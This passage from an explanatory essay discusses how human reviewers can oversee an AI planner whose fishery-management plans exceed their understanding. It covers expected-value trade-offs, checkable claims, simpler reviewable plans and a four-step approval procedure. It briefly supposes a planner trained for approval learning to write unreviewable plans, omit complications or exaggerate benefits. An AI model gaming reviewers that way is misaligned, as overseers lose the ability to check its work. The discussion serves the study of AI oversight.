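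An AI planner may be able to model effects that the reviewers can't. It might have read every study of seal diets and compared thousands of food webs. If the reviewers refuse whatever they can't follow, they may reject a good plan because of their own ignorance, but if they defer to the planner, their approval no longer protects anyone.

Suppose the planner submits 100 plans that the reviewers can't follow, and 95 of them are good. Each good plan brings a gain of 1, and each bad one a loss of 10. Approving them all yields 95 − 50 = 45, which is better than refusing them all. But if each bad plan brings a loss of 30, approving them all produces a net loss of 55.

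To choose between these policies, the reviewers would need to know how often the planner is wrong and how bad its mistakes can be. A good record on small plans with quick results is weak evidence of how the planner will do on a large plan whose results take ten years to appear. If some of the losses can't be recovered, subtracting them from the gains is misleading.

If the developers train the planner to get plans approved, either policy could also change the plans that reviewers receive. Approving whatever reviewers can't follow could teach the planner to write plans that nobody can follow, while refusing all such plans could teach it to leave out the complications.

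The planner can avoid some of this by giving the reviewers claims they can check. If it claims that seals eat almost none of the other fish in the invented food web, for example, an ecologist could test that by examining seals' stomachs, without repeating the work that led to the claim. The 2013 amendment asks governments to consider advice from independent experts, including on the quality of the proposer's data, and the fishery's reviewers could do the same. But nobody can check in advance that investors will not buy up the quota, because those investors don't exist yet.

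### Asking for a plan that is easier to review

Reviewers can also ask the planner for a less effective plan whose effects they can check. For example, according to the National Academies, researchers could design a gene drive that stops working after some time or when someone applies a chemical. It would probably achieve less than a drive that keeps spreading, but reviewers would have fewer effects to assess. Some changes require little sacrifice, such as adding a fluorescent marker that lets staff recognise a modified animal that has escaped.

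In the invented fishery, suppose the planner predicts 100,000 tonnes of hake after ten years under its full plan, and 85,000 tonnes under a simpler plan that cuts the quota and puts cameras on the boats. The reviewers can verify most of the reasoning for the second figure. Choosing the simpler plan would leave 15,000 tonnes less hake if the planner is right about the full plan, but 45,000 tonnes more if the full plan would leave only 40,000.

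The full plan is then better on average only if the planner has more than a 75% chance of being right. The reviewers should require more confidence if 40,000 tonnes is close to the level from which the stock can't recover.

The simpler plan would still involve a real loss, and the fishing towns would bear much of it. A government that always chose the easier plan to review would accept a similar loss each time, including when the planner had been right. Reviewers also can't easily check the planner's estimate of the loss from the simpler plan. If the planner exaggerated the benefits of the full plan, the simpler one would look worse than it was.

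A plan is easier to review when it has few important effects and people can observe those effects and trace them back to the plan. Even a short plan can be hard to review. "Ban all hake fishing" is only four words, but boats might switch to sole and still kill hake in their nets, while two ports might lose most of their income.

Sometimes a weaker plan would achieve nothing. If the managers of Macquarie Island had removed only half the rabbits, the survivors would have bred and soon been as numerous as before. In such cases, reviewers have to either judge the full plan or look for another way to reach the same goal.

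### A decision procedure

The criteria above lead to a procedure with four possible results. It is an untested synthesis, not an established standard. Reviewers would apply it separately to each part of a plan that could be carried out on its own, and compare the result with the alternatives, including doing nothing.

1. Could this part cause a loss that nobody can repair, or harm people who have not agreed to the risk? If a serious search finds no way for either to happen, approve it and monitor the results.
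2. If it could, would enforceable limits prevent that harm even if the planner's model is wrong? If so, approve it within those limits.
3. If nobody knows which limits would be safe, could a trial provide the answer? The trial must stay confined, reveal harm early enough for people to stop it, and cause only damage they can repair. If it meets these conditions and the people exposed to it consent, require the trial first.
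4. Otherwise, refuse this part and state what new evidence or change would reopen the decision.

The plan's proposers have to supply the evidence, and missing information counts against them. The exception is when refusal would also risk an unrecoverable loss. Reviewers should then compare all the options and choose the one that seems least likely to lead to such a loss, even if they can't model that option completely. If two options seem about equally safe, they should prefer the one that is easier to change later.

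The parts of the invented fishery plan get different results:

- **Quota cut: approve within limits.** It could put crews out of work without their agreement, so the authority has to compensate them and keep some quota for the northern port. It should also require cameras to detect discarded hake.
- **Seasonal leasing: approve within limits.** A separate cap for each port keeps one port from losing all its quota in a season.
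- **Permanent sale of quota: refuse.** A court might later treat quota as property, and a temporary trial would not show how owners behave once they can sell for good.
- **Seal cull: refuse for now.** Even a small cull might drive seals towards young hake, and a trial would probably take too long to reveal harm to the stock. The reviewers could reconsider after a study of the seals' diet and evidence from other coasts on how seals respond to hunting.

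The case for refusing the cull depends partly on the estimate that the quota cut alone lowers the yearly chance of collapse to 2%. If the hake keep declining after the cut, that estimate was probably too low. The reviewers should then reconsider the cull, even if they have learned nothing more about seals, because refusing it has become more dangerous.
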